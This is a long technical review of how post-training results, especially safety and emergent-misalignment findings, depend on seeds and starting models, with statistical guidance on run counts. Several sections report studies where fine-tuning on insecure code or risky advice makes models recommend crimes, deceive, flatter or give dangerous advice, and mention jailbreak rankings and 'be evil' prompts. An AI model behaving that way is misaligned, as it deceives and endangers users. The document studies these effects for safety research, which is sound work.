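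Suppose 90% of responses are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten opening words. If every refusal opens with the same word, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten words, the force is −0.08. Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to undo than varied ones. The formula does not include the amount of pretraining data, so a fast reversal doesn't by itself show that pretraining is pulling the model back.

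Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds, on four safety datasets that ranged from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. In both cases, models trained on the more uniform refusals lost safety faster, although they started at the same safety rate. In a separate test, safety quickly fell back to its baseline regardless of how long the safety training had lasted. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer alignment made safety fall faster.

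Another of their experiments shows that a behavioural test can miss the effects of earlier training. They aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the alignment until the models scored about the same as they had originally, and then aligned them again. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, even though the scores matched when relearning began. The same happened with emergent misalignment. Two chat models with equal scores could therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning because one of them had earlier training that its scores no longer reflect.

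In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for a return to pretrained behaviour. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen by the size of the gradient each produced. For Llama 3.1 8B, examples with large gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.2% to 15.1%, while examples with moderate gradients raised it to 4.9%. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version, with a KL divergence of 0.51 compared with 0.68 for the moderate ones. This fits elasticity, but part of the shift could reflect a change in format, because many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with short answers, where a chat model would normally write more.

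The speed of recovery can also depend on format. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage caused emergent misalignment. In the second, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

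### Repeating the emergent misalignment experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers, such as recommending crimes, to questions unrelated to programming. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for the same insecure code for a security course.

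The experiment is a good test of reproducibility because the data are public and the training is short. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried to reproduce it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another model scored each completion's alignment from 0 to 10. The result for each seed is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's.

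They found a significant gap on both seeds in two models and on only one seed in three others. The remaining seven models had no significant misalignment, though one of them has a result for only one seed. The table shows the gaps for the five models with a significant gap and for one of the other seven. The model types in the table come from the models' names.

| Model | Type | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
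|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Aligned | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | Aligned | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Base | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Aligned | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

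All three models whose results differed between seeds appear to be base models. Of the eight aligned models, two were affected on both seeds and six on neither. The starting model seems to matter a great deal here, and a team that tried the experiment on one small chat model might conclude that the effect doesn't exist.

The original control also fails to replicate in some models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. In GPT-4o, the teaching version had caused almost no misalignment.

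### When only one of two seeds is significant

The three mixed results do not by themselves show that the seed decided whether a model became misaligned, because a gap with p = 0.051 and one with p < 0.001 can easily come from the same underlying effect. To show that the seed mattered, one would have to test whether the two gaps differ from each other.

None of the three models provides clear evidence that the seeds differed. For Llama-3.1-70B, a p-value of 0.051 means the first gap is about 1.95 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is about 0.99/1.95 = 0.51. If the second gap is about as noisy, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of √(0.51² + 0.51²), or 0.72. That difference is 1.07, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. The same calculation gives p-values of about 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base.

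The clearest evidence comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected. Its two gaps have opposite signs and differ by 0.70 (p ≈ 0.005). Among 11 models with two seeds, at least one difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 20, so even this case isn't certain.

A model may also be labeled "consistent" by chance. Suppose that half of all possible seeds would give a significant result for some model. Two seeds would then both give a significant result a quarter of the time, both give a nonsignificant result a quarter of the time, and give different results half the time. More seeds probably wouldn't change the conclusion for DeepSeek-V3.1, because its gaps are large, but they easily could for the models near the threshold.

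### Do better-aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment after training on insecure code. Across their runs, the correlation between initial alignment and the change in alignment was −0.60. This resembles rebound, but there are good reasons not to treat it as confirmation.

The correlation between initial score and loss is partly built in, because the loss is the initial score minus the final one. If every model ended with the same final score, the models that started out best aligned would automatically have lost the most. The reported p-value of 0.002 also seems to count each model's two runs as separate observations. If each of the 12 models were counted once, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.04.

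The relationship is also much weaker for the gap between insecure and secure code, where the correlation is −0.15 (p = 0.50). Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that well-aligned models may simply lose more alignment under any fine-tuning, and that insecure code may add a similar amount of harm to each model. Better alignment scores also did not consistently protect Tice and colleagues' models from emergent misalignment.

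### Does model size matter?

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between parameter count and the gap (p = 0.012, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters). Results on EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, show no clear relationship with model size.

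EMERGE covers eight chat models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one seed for each combination. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, on 3,202 test items, and leaves out items from the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 10% to 28% and a rise from 60% to 68% both score 0.2, because each covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 100%, the worst possible result. The table gives the average over all datasets and behaviours.

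| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |

The correlation between size and score in this table is about −0.06. The results probably disagree mainly because they cover different ranges of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends heavily on models with at least 200 billion parameters, and EMERGE has none above 70 billion. Among Schreiber and Goldstein's five aligned models of up to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the average gap is only about 0.05. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is no sign of one in the range that EMERGE covers.

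The difference in metrics is a less likely explanation. EMERGE compares each model with its own starting model, while Schreiber and Goldstein compare two fine-tuned models. But for 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts. These controls scored near zero, so using them as the baseline would have changed little. Domingues and colleagues also ranked the models with Betley and colleagues' eight questions and got a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.88). On those questions, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller chat models.

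The choice of training data could matter more. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. EMERGE also covers much more than code, so the difference in data doesn't obviously explain why it found no trend. But the medical correlation includes the same very large models and may depend on them just as heavily.

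EMERGE uses one seed per combination, so its error bars cover only the variation from the choice of test items. If training noise is independent between runs, averaging over 13 datasets reduces its standard deviation to 1/√13, or about 28%, of its value in a single run. More seeds might change the order of the four models between 0.197 and 0.236, but they are unlikely to close the gap between Ministral and Gemma 4.

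Neither experiment isolates the effect of model size, since the models also differ in family, pretraining and alignment. Some differences may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed because its unusual architecture meant their LoRA adapters reached the attention components of only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its high score may reflect a loss of competence.

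The average also does not show what kind of misbehaviour fine-tuning produced. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of EMERGE's behaviours.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. For each of the seven runs with a significant gap, they looked for the latest checkpoint without one. By that checkpoint, the model had gained an average of 93% of the coding skill it would learn, and more than 90% in five of the seven runs.

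The right stopping point varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, and at step 12 the model had learned only 75% of the task. A team therefore can't safely reuse a stopping point from another run, even its own. The test for a safe checkpoint is also lenient. A checkpoint passes if its gap isn't statistically significant, so a small or noisy evaluation could miss a real gap.

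Early stopping may hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two models with system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the version trained on secure code. With several hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping therefore seems to have worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1 than in Qwen3-235B.

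It worked much less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the fall in training loss, and no model could complete even 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similarly close connection between learning the advice and becoming misaligned when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They tried several learning-rate schedules, looking for one that would teach the advice with less harm elsewhere. On their larger test sets, when one run had learned the advice better than another, it scored at most about 4 points out of 100 better.

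For closed models whose checkpoints aren't available, a lower learning rate may help. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which reduced the alignment gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points while retaining 97.7% of task performance. They tried only one reduced rate.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow dataset harms its alignment much more on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the starting model already contains information about which questions will be affected most. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards.

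For each question, they measured how strongly its activations pointed along 150 reference directions, then fitted a simple linear model to the squared values. This model explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores on held-out questions. Activations from the original pretrained model worked as well as those from the chat model. The pretrained model's own alignment scores were less informative. Their correlation with the scores after fine-tuning averaged about 0.3, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation.

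The prediction might not depend on this starting model. Activations encode what a question is about, and any misaligned model may give misaligned answers more often to questions about weapons or medicine. A useful control would make the same predictions from an unrelated model's activations. If they were just as accurate, the result would depend more on the questions than on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues propose a related comparison, with a pretrained model from another family, as future work. They have so far made these predictions only for Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters.

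Nadaf found a related signal in the gradients of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before training, he calculated how much the first update on the fine-tuning data would favour misaligned answers to each of a set of unrelated prompts. These values correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes after up to 375 steps of training. This fits the first-order approximation, but much of the correlation arises because some prompts are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data.

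### Do separate fine-tuning runs use the same mechanism?

If different fine-tuning runs produce misalignment through the same internal mechanism, a monitor or remedy developed for one model might work on another. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a shared mechanism. They used the difference between a model's average activations for misaligned and aligned answers as a "misalignment direction". Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

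Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between separately trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. The relevant directions were already present in the chat model before fine-tuning. Adding them to the original chat model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Blocking them throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the relevant directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this isn't yet a practical remedy.

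In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between tokens, by their contribution to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring each model's top five heads to their original outputs reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Restoring random heads from the same layers had much less effect. These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

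The agreement may depend on the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses two 32-billion-parameter chat models to compare training on advice or general conversation with training on data in a code format. The directions from advice and conversation were similar to each other, but their similarity to the directions from code was low and sometimes negative. Removing a model's own direction reduced its misalignment, while removing the direction from insecure code increased it. Much of the earlier evidence comes from medical, financial and sports datasets that all consist of bad advice, so the directions may have been similar because the data were similar.

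All these comparisons are also between fine-tuned copies of one starting model. Such copies often stay in the same region of weights, so some agreement is expected. Researchers can't compare directions from separately pretrained models in the same way, because each pretraining run develops its own internal coordinates, and head 4 in one model may not do the same job as head 4 in another. They would first have to find a mapping between the two models, or test whether an equivalent intervention works in both. Nadaf also examined only a chat model, so the experiments can't show whether the shared structure came from pretraining or from the developer's alignment training.

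## How to check whether a result depends on the starting model

A team that has trained one model from one starting model can describe how the trained model behaves, but it needs more evidence to make a broader claim, such as that the recipe works on other base models. The table lists the available checks, roughly from least to most resource-intensive, and the claim each one supports if the result holds up.

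| Check | Extra training | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Record the exact starting weights and their history | None | Another team can begin from the same place |
| Test the finished model again | None | This model scores X, within the evaluation noise |
| Repeat post-training with new seeds | One post-training run per seed | The recipe gives about X from this starting model |
| Repeat it from a second checkpoint | The same again | The result doesn't depend on exactly where the previous stage stopped |
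| Repeat it from a second pretraining run on the same data | The same again, plus the pretraining run if none is available | The result doesn't depend on the chance outcome of one pretraining run |
| Repeat it from a second model family | The same again | The result isn't specific to one family |

Testing a second model family often costs less than a new pretraining run, since many base models are free to download. This check comes last because model families differ in so many ways that a different result is hard to explain.

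The record of the starting model should give the repository, branch and step, and a checksum of the weight files so that any later change to them can be detected. It should also say whether the developers chose the model as the best of several runs or made it by averaging several checkpoints. If a team converts the weights to another file format, it should check that the outputs still match. Chang and colleagues compared the outputs with those from the original code at each model size.

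Testing one extra starting model can disprove a general claim but can only weakly support it. Suppose an effect doesn't appear with 30% of possible starting models. A team that tests one extra model has a 70% chance of finding no exception, and a team that tests three has a 34% chance.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether two starting models lead to different refusal rates. It trains n models from each. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The usual 5% significance test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), which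 gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies this formula to RL experiments whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. The middle column below gives the resulting values. The last column is for a team that wants to show that two starting models give practically the same result.

| Difference or margin | Runs per starting model to detect a difference | Runs per starting model to show equivalence |
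|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 18 |
| 3 points | 44 | 48 |
| 2 points | 98 | 108 |

Equivalence needs a separate test because a nonsignificant difference between two or three runs is no evidence that the starting model doesn't matter. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend choosing a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. When the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of success requires about 2(1.645 + 1.28)² σ² / δ² runs, where δ is now the margin. They apply this to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other and the margin was 0.01, but the comparison had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence and needed about 12 runs per method.

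Both formulas assume σ is known, but a few pilot runs give a poor estimate of it. The three Greek fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which implies 13 runs per arm to detect a 5-point difference. But an estimate from three runs is so uncertain that the number needed could be anywhere from 4 to about 480. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence bound on the pilot variance makes the final experiment much less likely to be too small. They also advise using at least five runs per method, because their formula is unreliable below that.

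The number of runs needed grows with σ², so reducing the noise can be more efficient than adding runs. Verma reports that storing weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third, and the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. But the 4-bit format changes the training recipe, so the result may not apply to training at normal precision.

### When the concern is a failed run

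An average score can meet a requirement even when some runs fail. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned nine models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of training data and repeating each combination 59 times. One combination using RoBERTa-large averaged 0.884, above the required score of 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below 0.70. Of the 27 combinations whose average met the requirement, 15 had more than 10% of their runs fall below it.

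If a recipe fails with probability ε, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, this chance first drops below 10% at n = 22, so a team needs 22 runs without a failure to be 90% confident that the failure rate is under 10%. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at the 90% level, with a failure rate of up to 37%. To be 95% confident that the rate is under 5%, a team needs 59 runs without a failure.

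The same calculation would apply to starting models if a team could draw them at random from all the ones it cares about. But teams use whichever models are available, so five successes on popular base models are weaker evidence than the 37% suggests.

### Why evaluation noise can't stand in for training noise

The error bar on a benchmark score leaves out training noise, so it is not a suitable estimate of σ, even though it requires no extra training.

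In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training seeds of one method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, a standard deviation of about 24 points. Sampling one new answer per problem from a single finished model gives a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points. By the formula, detecting a 5-point difference takes 4 runs per arm with the smaller standard deviation and about 350 with the larger.

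Adding runs doesn't help if the analysis ignores the variation between them. Knopov and Shvai simulated experiments with large training noise and computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling only the test items. The intervals contained the true difference about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs.

Evaluation noise is still worth measuring, because two finished models can't be ranked without an estimate of it. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count objects in images, repeated every evaluation three times. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 points, so two single scores had to differ by about 1.9 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.70) to count as different. But the standard deviation ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points depending on the model and the test condition, so one model's figure may be far off for another.

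### What pairing can save

Pairing runs can reduce the number needed when something affects both sides of a comparison equally. If paired results have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ², so the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the earlier example needs 8 pairs instead of 16 runs per arm.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model on the same scenarios works well for evaluation. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) compared 13 fine-tuned versions of a model with the original in 100 simulated scenarios. For each scenario, it subtracted the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's, which removed the variation from some scenarios being harder than others.

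Pairing training runs by seed is less reliable. Two starting models trained with the same seed may see the examples in the same order, but that order may not affect both models in the same way. A team should estimate ρ from pilot runs before counting on any saving. Pairing by base model is more promising for comparing two post-training methods, as the figures in the next part show.

### More seeds or more base models

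To estimate a recipe's average result over many base models, a team has to decide how to divide its runs between base models and seeds. Write each result as the overall average, plus a deviation due to the base model, plus a deviation due to the post-training seed. With B base models and S seeds for each, the base-model deviations average out over B values and the seed deviations over B × S values. The variance of the team's estimate is therefore

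σ_b²/B + σ_s²/(BS)

where σ_b is the standard deviation across base models and σ_s is the standard deviation across seeds.

Chang and colleagues estimated σ_b and σ_s for average non-refusal rates in their jailbreak experiment, using their automatic judge's labels. For base models pretrained on the same data, σ_b was 2.7 points and σ_s was 2.1 points.

| Base models | Seeds for each | Post-training runs | Typical error, in points |
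|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | About 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 |

Three post-training runs reduce the error to 1.99 points if each uses a different base model, but only to about 3.0 if they share one. With a single base model, the error can't fall below 2.7 points no matter how many seeds the team runs. Reaching an error of 1 point would take 12 base models with one seed each.

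For other models, these numbers are only an illustration. Even in this experiment, the data don't show that results vary more across base models than across seeds, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two variances runs from −0.6 to 6.9 squared points. The advice to spread runs over base models holds whichever variance is larger, because using more base models for a fixed number of post-training runs reduces the first term of the formula and leaves the second unchanged.

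The advice does change if the team has to pay for pretraining. Let a base model cost C_b and a post-training run cost C_s. The lowest error for a given budget comes from choosing S near

√( (σ_s²/σ_b²) × (C_b/C_s) )

With Chang and colleagues' figures of about 745 GPU-hours for pretraining and 30 for post-training, this is about 4 seeds per base model. Two base models with four seeds each would give an error of about 2.1 points and take 1,730 GPU-hours, while three base models with one seed each would give an error of 1.99 points and take 2,325. If the base models are free to download, using one seed for each estimates the average most efficiently, though a team needs at least two seeds on some of them to measure the training noise.

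If a team wants to detect a 2-point difference between two post-training methods, and its results vary as much as these did, it would need 47 base models per method when using a separate set for each. If it applied both methods to the same base models, and each base model raised or lowered both results equally, it would need only 18 in total. It would need more than 18 if some base models suit one method better than the other.

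### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Chang and colleagues found with OLMo 2 1B that averages can match even when a team has used the wrong starting model, so a careful check also compares responses to individual prompts. The noise-corrected correlation described earlier does this, but it requires the reliability of each model's refusal rates. If the rates from two halves of a model's responses correlate at h across prompts, the reliability of the rates from all its responses is 2h/(1 + h).

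For example, if the halves correlate at 0.90 for both models, each model's reliability is about 0.95, and a raw correlation of 0.77 between the models becomes about 0.81 after correction. The team then needs to compare this figure with the corrected correlation between two models that share a starting model and differ only in their post-training seed. If that correlation is also about 0.81, the starting model has no visible effect on which prompts succeed, but if it is 0.98, the effect is large.

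Chang and colleagues' 20 responses per prompt gave a reliability of about 0.945. Under the standard formula for adjusting reliability to the number of samples, 5 responses would give about 0.81 and one would give about 0.46, so a team with similar prompts could use 5 responses, but one would be too few. A team with only one answer to each item can use pairwise disagreement, one of the measures that Du and Nguyen tested. Pairwise disagreement is the share of items on which two models give different answers, averaged over all pairs of models.

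Running extra post-training seeds adds very little to this check. When Chang and colleagues used one model's pattern of failures to represent all models trained on the same data, about 67% of the error came from the base model, 27% from sampling the responses and 6% from the post-training seed. Rankings of attacks also depend more on the pretraining run than on the post-training seed. When one jailbreak format beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases with a new post-training seed and in 25.3% with a new pretraining run. Before publishing such a ranking, a red team should test it on a second pretraining run if one exists.

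### Testing candidates with a trial update

Tests of the starting models can miss differences that only appear during the next stage of training, such as the uneven erosion of refusals in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. A team choosing between starting models can check for such differences by running a short part of the planned training on each one and measuring its behaviour before and after.

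Every candidate should get the same data, in the same order, with the same learning rates that the full run would use at that point. The measurements should include behaviour that the training doesn't target, such as refusals when the training is on mathematics.

Suppose two candidate starting models both refuse 89% of 1,000 harmful requests. After 100 training steps, one refuses 80% and the other 86%. The 6-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of requests, so the two trained models probably differ. To show that the starting models caused the difference, the team would have to repeat the trial with a few seeds, which is practical because each trial is short.

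*TuneAhead* (2026) offers some evidence that short trials are informative. It predicts a fine-tuned model's final performance from features of the dataset and signals from a brief probe run. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs, its predictions were more accurate than those made by using a smaller stand-in model or by extending the early part of the training curve. Its error fell sharply as the probe run got longer, then levelled off after about 100 steps. But the experiments mostly use LoRA, and the probe signals may mean something different in another base model.

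*TuneAhead* also predicts performance on the task, and side effects may take longer to appear. The models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, which is why early stopping helped. A 100-step trial that shows no harm is therefore weak evidence that the full run will be safe, so trials are better for ruling out candidates than for approving them. For DPO, a training-free score such as RewardRank could narrow the list of candidates before the trials.

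### Testing more than one checkpoint

A comparison of two starting models at the end of training can depend on when training stopped, so it helps to test several checkpoints from each run. This shows whether one starting model stays ahead throughout or their ranking changes.

Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so ten checkpoints from each of two runs provide only two independent results. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run and groups them by run when it calculates standard errors.

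The team should also decide in advance which checkpoint it will report. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 2.3 points on average. The overestimate is larger on small tests because their scores are noisier. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a set of about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500.

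The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first. Verma compared several ways to stabilize RL and found that one led on validation accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. Both results are correct, but a team that chose its measure after seeing them could present either method as the best.

### Repeating one run exactly

Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* describes training a model with 163 million parameters twice from the same seed, on different rented machines more than a month apart. The two runs produced bit-for-bit identical weights. Chang and colleagues' reruns of a larger model diverged, however, so a fixed seed may not be enough. For another model, Thomas had needed three extra PyTorch settings. Two of them restrict the software to deterministic operations, and the third stops it from choosing the fastest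 routine by trial at the start of a run.

An exact repeat confirms that the published code, data and settings are complete, and it helps engineers find bugs. But identical runs add no information about training noise.

In Thomas's next experiments, two new seeds lowered the loss on test data from 3.692 to 3.673 and 3.654 without any change to the recipe. Both drops are larger than the 0.014 from an earlier recipe change, which limited the size of the gradients. Yet repeating that earlier comparison with the original seed would give exactly 0.014 every time.

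Thomas then varied the seed for the initial weights and the seed for the rest of training separately. The standard deviations were 0.012 and 0.009, and Thomas concluded that the initial weights matter more. But with three runs in each set, a ratio at least this far from 1 would occur about two times in three even if both seeds mattered equally.

Even when training is deterministic, two starting models may produce different results partly by chance, because training can amplify tiny differences in the starting weights. Researchers therefore have to repeat each run with other seeds to find out how much of the difference is due to the starting model.

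Deterministic testing has a similar limitation. If a model gives the same answers every time, its scores on repeated tests have a standard deviation of zero, but it could still score differently on other questions or after another training run.

### When repeated runs cost too much

Nobody can repeat a training run 16 times for the largest models. Even the 32-billion-parameter RL run that Zheng and colleagues describe took about 11,000 GPU-hours, so 16 runs from each of two starting models would take about 360,000. Several methods that use less compute can provide only part of the missing evidence.

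When some fine-tuned models have only one seed, researchers can estimate their training noise from models that have several. Nadaf did this by using the average seed variance of the models with several seeds for those with one. This gives wider error bars than resampling the test prompts alone, and they better reflect the uncertainty. The method assumes that all the models are equally noisy, which is often false when they come from different starting models.

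A team can also use each run in several comparisons. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of on-or-off design choices, most with two seeds. Each choice was switched on in half of the runs, so every comparison used the results of all 16 combinations. If σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, the standard error of each effect was about σ/2.8. Testing one choice at a time with two runs on each side would give a standard error of σ. A team could include the starting model as one of the choices. The second seed was still necessary to measure the noise. With one seed, the researchers had to estimate it from the spread of the effects, and their estimate was almost three times the value they later measured.

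Small models are cheap enough to pretrain repeatedly, and public collections such as DataDecide and PolyPythias include several pretraining runs on the same data. Comparing a method's results across such runs can show that the method is sensitive to the pretraining run, but not how sensitive it would be with a much larger model.

Models that others have already post-trained can also help predict which problems a new RL run will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested this on two base models. On the first, the improvements in a single existing post-trained checkpoint correlated at 0.37 with those in a new run, compared with 0.28 for the best signal from the base model alone. On the second, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. These correlations are modest, and the method requires someone to have already post-trained the same base model.

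None of these methods measures how much a second frontier pretraining run would differ from the first. A developer with only one such run can still vary the later stages, which usually cost far less, and can limit its claims to the model it has. It should also retest jailbreaks after each new pretraining run, even if the data and safety training are unchanged.

### What developers disclose

Published descriptions of models rarely include enough information to make these checks. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 popular fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, including 200 chosen at random from a larger pool. Of the 198 randomly chosen models with documentation, 56% had a listed random seed, but only three (1.5%) had results from more than one training run. None of the 300 had a stated failure rate. Two released models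 were described as the best of three seeds, without results for the other two.

Large developers sometimes test several versions of a model during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of snapshots from different points in training, some with safety training and some without. Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. To assess dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot achieved.

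Taking the highest score is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but it doesn't estimate a typical result. For refusals, the cautious choice would be the lowest score. The snapshots also come from training one model, so they show how behaviour changed during that training but not what another pretraining run would have produced. The card's description of training covers data sources and methods, but not seeds or repeated runs.

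A short report could cover most of what another team needs:

- The starting model's repository, branch, step and checksum, its earlier training stages, and how the developers selected it.
- What each seed controls, and which stages the team repeated.
- The number of runs from each starting model, with every score, including those of failed and discarded runs.
- Training noise and evaluation noise as separate figures, with the number of runs and test items behind each.
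- The smallest difference that matters, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, both fixed before training.
- Agreement on individual prompts, both within and between starting models.
- Behaviour before and after training, including behaviour that the training didn't target.
- Hardware, software versions and any settings for deterministic execution.
- The broadest claim that the repeated stages support, such as "this recipe, from this checkpoint".
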